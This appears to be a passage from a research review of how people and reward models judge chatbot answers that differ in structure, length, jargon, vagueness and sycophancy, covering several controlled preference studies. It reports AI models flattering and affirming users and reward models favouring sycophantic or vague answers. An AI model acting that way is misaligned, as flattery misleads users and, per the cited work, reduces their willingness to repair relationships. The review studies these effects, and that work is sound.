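For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and turned every answer into a RATE pair, with the attribute exaggerated in one version. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Most of the questions for vagueness were about research on language technology.

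Three people judged each pair. They chose a version or declared a tie, and briefly explained why. For four of the attributes, the judges were Prolific participants who had passed the platform's assessment for work on AI tasks. Judging vagueness required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers, who knew the hypothesis, judged those pairs.

The human percentages below exclude pairs without a clear majority. The last column is an average over four reward models trained on the same preference data.

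| Attribute | Most readers chose the version with more of it | Readers who sided with the majority | Reward models chose that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% of pairs | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | 74.1% | just under 50% |
| Length | 33.7% | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 77.3% | 47.5% |

The reward models also chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than the human judges did. With roughly 90 pairs per attribute, the human percentages are uncertain by up to 10 points either way.

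Majority voting makes these preferences look stronger than they are. The version with more jargon won 20.9% of the pairs, and on average 77.3% of a pair's readers sided with the majority. If that rate was the same whichever version won, jargon received a share of individual votes of about

$$0.209 \times 0.773 + 0.791 \times 0.227 \approx 0.34$$

The same calculation gives 43% for longer answers and 74% for structured ones. Readers clearly liked structure and disliked jargon, but only mildly disliked length.

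The even result for sycophancy is what we would expect if readers were indifferent to the flattery, so it doesn't show that half of them enjoy it. If three people choose by tossing coins, they all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so on average 75% of them side with the majority. For the sycophancy pairs, the figure was 74.1%. Readers also had little reason to enjoy the flattery, because it was meant for someone else, and GPT-4o was instructed not to be "over the top".

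In the length pairs, GPT-4o had to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, so the extra words could add little information. This may be why readers leaned towards the shorter version. Participants in the PRISM data rated longer answers higher, but people can value what long answers usually contain and still dislike padding.

The result for structure is open to some doubt because the paper's printed instruction for making a structured answer less structured is a copy of the one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a printing mistake, since readers saw a difference they cared about. But if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, many of the pairs may have compared two structured answers.

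### The same attributes in ordinary data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The controlled pairs thus strengthen the evidence that people prefer structure but reverse the result for jargon. Majority voting may explain much of the gap for structure, because the 74% of individual votes it received is not far above 65.5%. Voting can't explain the reversal for jargon, which received only about a third of the individual votes.

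Confounding might explain why the pairs and ordinary data gave different results. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, people who ask technical questions tend to get jargon and also to like it. But the answers in the pairs also differed more sharply than answers in ordinary data do. The instructions first asked GPT-4o for "advanced jargon" and then for language that a non-expert could easily understand. Readers were comparing a deliberately difficult answer with a deliberately easy one, so their choices don't show how they would react to an occasional technical term.

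Across the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. To interpret this figure, it helps to know how often they would disagree if their choices were unrelated. If people choose a version in a share $p$ of pairs and a model chooses it in a share $q$, unrelated choices differ in a share

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If the reward models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on 19% of the pairs for structure, 50% for sycophancy and 49% for jargon. They actually disagreed on 12.6% for structure and 40.6% for sycophancy, although people and reward models chose the sycophantic version about equally often. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, slightly worse than unrelated choices would have done. Some of this disagreement doesn't reflect errors by the models, because nobody can predict a majority that arose by chance,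 and many of the majorities for sycophancy may have arisen that way.

### Telling people kindly that they are wrong

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, which is easy to confuse with flattery. It means using language that shows a willingness to engage with another person's view, even while disagreeing with it. Typical signs are hedging, acknowledging the other perspective and pointing out areas of agreement.

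The texts were replies to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and asked whether they were in the wrong. Every reply and every rewrite said that they were. Two hundred participants each judged five pairs from a pool of 100. Half of the pairs started from a human comment and half from a model's answer.

| | Human-written base texts | Model-written base texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on a seven-point scale | 1.50 | 0.13 |
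| Which reply the asker would be more likely to listen to | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Whom the participant would rather ask for advice | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Increase in receptiveness, in standard deviations | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| Average change in length, in words | +6.5 | −0.6 |

The second and third rows use a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite). An average of 1.00 is halfway between indifference and a definite preference for the rewrite, while 0.24 is close to indifference. In the second row, participants predicted which reply the asker would listen to. All these effects remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for length.

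The effect was about four times as large for human-written texts as for model-written ones. Rewriting increased the human texts' receptiveness somewhat more, but not by nearly enough to explain this. Isley and colleagues point to how receptive the originals already were. Preference for the rewrite fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original, and the models' originals were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones. That would account for 0.49 of the 0.76-point difference. But the researchers estimated this slope from both kinds of text together, so it may partly reflect other differences between them.

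One such difference is polish. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the human comments, while each model rewrote its own answers under a less forceful prompt. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may also be more fluent, and a hasty Reddit comment has more room for improvement in fluency than a model's answer. Rewriting the comments a second time to make them less receptive, as RATE would, could show how much of the 1.00 came from polish.

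The rewriting may also have changed different things in the two groups. The receptiveness score combines ten features, and hostility has by far the largest weight. One human comment in the wider collection ends, "Grow up and be a damn parent." Removing an insult like that and adding an acknowledgment to an already polite answer both raise the score, but readers probably care more about the insult. For an assistant that is already polite, the effect should be closer to 0.24.

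Sympathy with the asker doesn't explain the preference. Among participants who had already said the asker was in the wrong, the averages in the second row were 1.17 and 0.28. The benefit may still be specific to personal advice, since the humble political arguments Tierney and colleagues tested seemed less aggressive but slightly less persuasive.

Isley and colleagues also found that asking a model to be more receptive made both its tone and its verdicts kinder, which would have spoiled the experiment if they had made each pair with two different prompts. They compared a model's verdict when the asker told the story with its verdict when a neutral narrator did. A score of 0.50 means that the narrator made no difference on balance, and a higher score means that the model was more lenient when the asker told the story. Asking for more receptiveness raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to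 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead answered first and then rewrote their answers, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

### Sycophantic verdicts and confident wording

Other experiments deliberately change the verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people read responses from an AI or talk to one that either affirmed a person's conduct in a conflict or did not. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants tried three chatbots and picked one to continue talking to. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed only how confident a model sounded when it explained a moral judgment.

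| Study | What differed | Participants | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, written scenarios | Whether the AI affirmed the user's conduct | 804 | Random assignment; humanlike and machinelike styles | Quality 0.64 points higher, out of 7 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversation | The same | 800 | Random assignment; everyone discussed a conflict of their own | Quality 0.46 points higher, out of 7 |
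| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot | 500 | Everyone tried all three; no sign of an order effect | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Park and colleagues | Hedged, neutral or confident wording | 800 | Word substitution; check for changes in length | Confident instead of neutral wording: no clear effect on trust or agreement, 39% lower odds of reporting an error |

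Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic replies told users they had acted well, and also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. The higher ratings are the combined effect of these differences. Training on such ratings is still risky, because the same replies made participants less willing to repair the relationship.

These results seem to conflict with the even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The fact that their readers judged flattery of someone else can't fully explain the difference, because the participants in Cheng and colleagues' written scenarios did too. Being told that you were right in a quarrel may matter more than a few agreeable phrases. The results may also differ because Bharadwaj and colleagues' readers saw both versions side by side, which makes flattery easier to notice, while each of Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one. Showing the same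 pairs both ways would test this.

In the chatbot study, participants picking at random would have chosen each of the three chatbots 33% of the time. People who chose the sycophantic one were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Each participant had a different conversation with each chatbot, so the study can't identify which attribute made people feel understood.

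Park and colleagues had much tighter control, because they changed only expressions such as "might" and "definitely". They used 800 explanations, so the result doesn't depend on a few texts. Some explanations contained deliberate errors, and participants had to say whether they saw one. Confident wording made participants report errors less often, which Park and colleagues interpret as a sign of less scrutiny.

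However, their estimate covers all the explanations, including the correct ones, in which 15.5% of readers reported an error. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling real errors from imagined ones. Either way, measuring only trust and agreement would have shown no effect of confidence.

### Can language models replace the readers?

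A language model could judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but its judgments would be useful only if the target attribute affected them as it affects people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models they tested as judges favored sycophancy more often than people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the human majority.

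Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, found another exaggerated response in an experiment that left the texts unchanged. People and 13 models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, with GPT-4's versions, and chose the one that better matched a named style. When the labels were correct, people chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time. Swapping the labels, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be Queneau's, raised that share to 61.5%. Among the models, the share rose from 29.8% to 64.1%, an increase 2.5 times as large. Newer models may do better, but this would need to be checked against human judgments.

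*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) repeated six published conjoint experiments with models as synthetic respondents. The six include the experiments on immigrants and on candidates' gender that other researchers had reanalysed. Each of five models received the real participants' demographic details and judged the profiles those participants had seen.

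The models passed the easiest test in all 13 experimental setups. This test compares how often each attribute level appears among the profiles that models and people choose. Choosing at random would probably pass it too. Suppose a trait appears in half of all candidates and in 60% of those people choose. It would appear in 50% of candidates chosen at random. The distance between these two distributions is 0.07 on Hung and colleagues' measure, below their limit of 0.3.

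Harder tests gave worse results:

- The models usually got the direction of most AMCEs right.
- Their typical error in the size of an AMCE was often more than 5 percentage points, which is about as large as a typical AMCE in published studies.
- The share of their estimates that fell inside the human 95% intervals rarely exceeded 70%. A second human sample of the same size would manage about 83%.
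- Effects within subgroups matched less well than overall effects.
- No model predicted individual participants' choices well enough to meet the researchers' standard.

The estimates also differed between models by more than sampling error would explain. Hung and colleagues chose affordable models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. But the original results were already public, so the models may have learned some of them in training. Hung and colleagues therefore consider their results an upper bound, which is reasonable for these models but not for newer ones.

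Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion with GPT-5.4. To avoid the problem of published results, they questioned the model before their human survey results appeared. A broad sample of 2,907 Americans read pairs of life stories, several paragraphs long, and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. GPT-5.4 then judged the same pairs.

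Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first, partly because people are inconsistent. Participants who saw a pair again in a second survey made the same choice 74% of the time, close to what Clayton and colleagues found in conjoint surveys. That rate implies that people answered at random about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 when it answered directly.

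People also differ in taste, while GPT-5.4 seems to choose as the typical American would. After allowing for noise and differences in taste, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identifies the life most people prefer in 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons. These estimates have standard errors of about 12 points, so they don't show that either way of answering is better.

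GPT-5.4 was less accurate about how much each attribute matters. The first two rows below compare its valuations, measured in income, with people's.

| | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |
| Effect of being shown first | 5 times as strong, in the opposite direction | 1.7 times as strong, in the same direction |

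The human valuations are uncertain, so only the 127% shows a statistically significant disagreement with people. The last row shows that researchers need to randomise the order of texts for models as well as for people.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that a model can predict what most people prefer, while Hung and colleagues emphasise that it gets effect sizes wrong. Neither found that a model could reproduce differences between people. Giving GPT-5.4 a person's demographic details and answers to an attitude questionnaire did not meaningfully improve its predictions. If people had opposite preferences that averaged to zero, a model like this could not reveal them.

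Using a model as a judge would also save less money than you might expect from its accuracy. Researchers could have a model judge thousands of pairs, have people judge a random sample of them, and use the sample to correct the model's average. If the model's choices have a correlation of $\rho$ with individual people's choices, this reduces the number of human judgments needed by a fraction of up to $\rho^2$. With the best correlation Abdel Haq and colleagues found, 0.36, the reduction is at most 13%.

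### Does a better reward model show what people care about?

Some researchers use counterfactual pairs to train reward models, without asking people about the pairs at all. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call their method Crome. It has three main steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
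2. The language model rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these attributes. The better version automatically counts as the preferred one.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither answers the question.

For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is smallest when $\Delta = 0$, so it discourages the reward model from favouring either answer for its length or style.

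One version of Crome, built on Gemma-2-9B, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. The gain is useful, but the labels in steps 2 and 3 are assumptions about people, who might well prefer the shorter or politer of two irrelevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, their method approximately recovers the effects of the attributes that matter. But the proof assumes that style and length have no effect on the true reward, which is one of the things a study of human preferences would need to test.

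Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, trained reward models to ignore length. When a reward model preferred a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but switched to B after GPT-4o-mini cut A to about the same length, they trained the model to prefer B to the shortened A. This label assumes that the shortened version has the same content as A. They checked this with a classifier, but Han's experience shows that shortening an answer can easily remove hedges and questions.

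They tested the retrained model on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, but guessing would score 50%. The model also did no better than guessing on the first version of RewardBench, where its accuracy was 50.6%. Retraining had removed its strong length bias, but neither test shows that it had learned what people prefer instead. An assistant trained with it did give answers about half as long as before and win slightly more comparisons in an automated evaluation (32.6%, up from 28.5%), so the model must have learned something useful.

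Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining experiment gives the clearest reason not to infer human preferences from a better reward model. They had GPT-4o add one of the five attributes to responses that annotators had rejected, then trained the reward models to prefer the originally chosen responses. Average disagreement with readers fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and disagreement on jargon, which readers disliked, fell by 17 points.

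The researchers used the same kind of label for structure, although readers had preferred the structured version in about 90% of pairs. Disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That increase could be due to chance, but there was clearly no improvement like the one for jargon. RewardBench scores hardly changed in either case, so only the pairs that people had judged showed that one set of labels matched readers' preferences and the other contradicted them.
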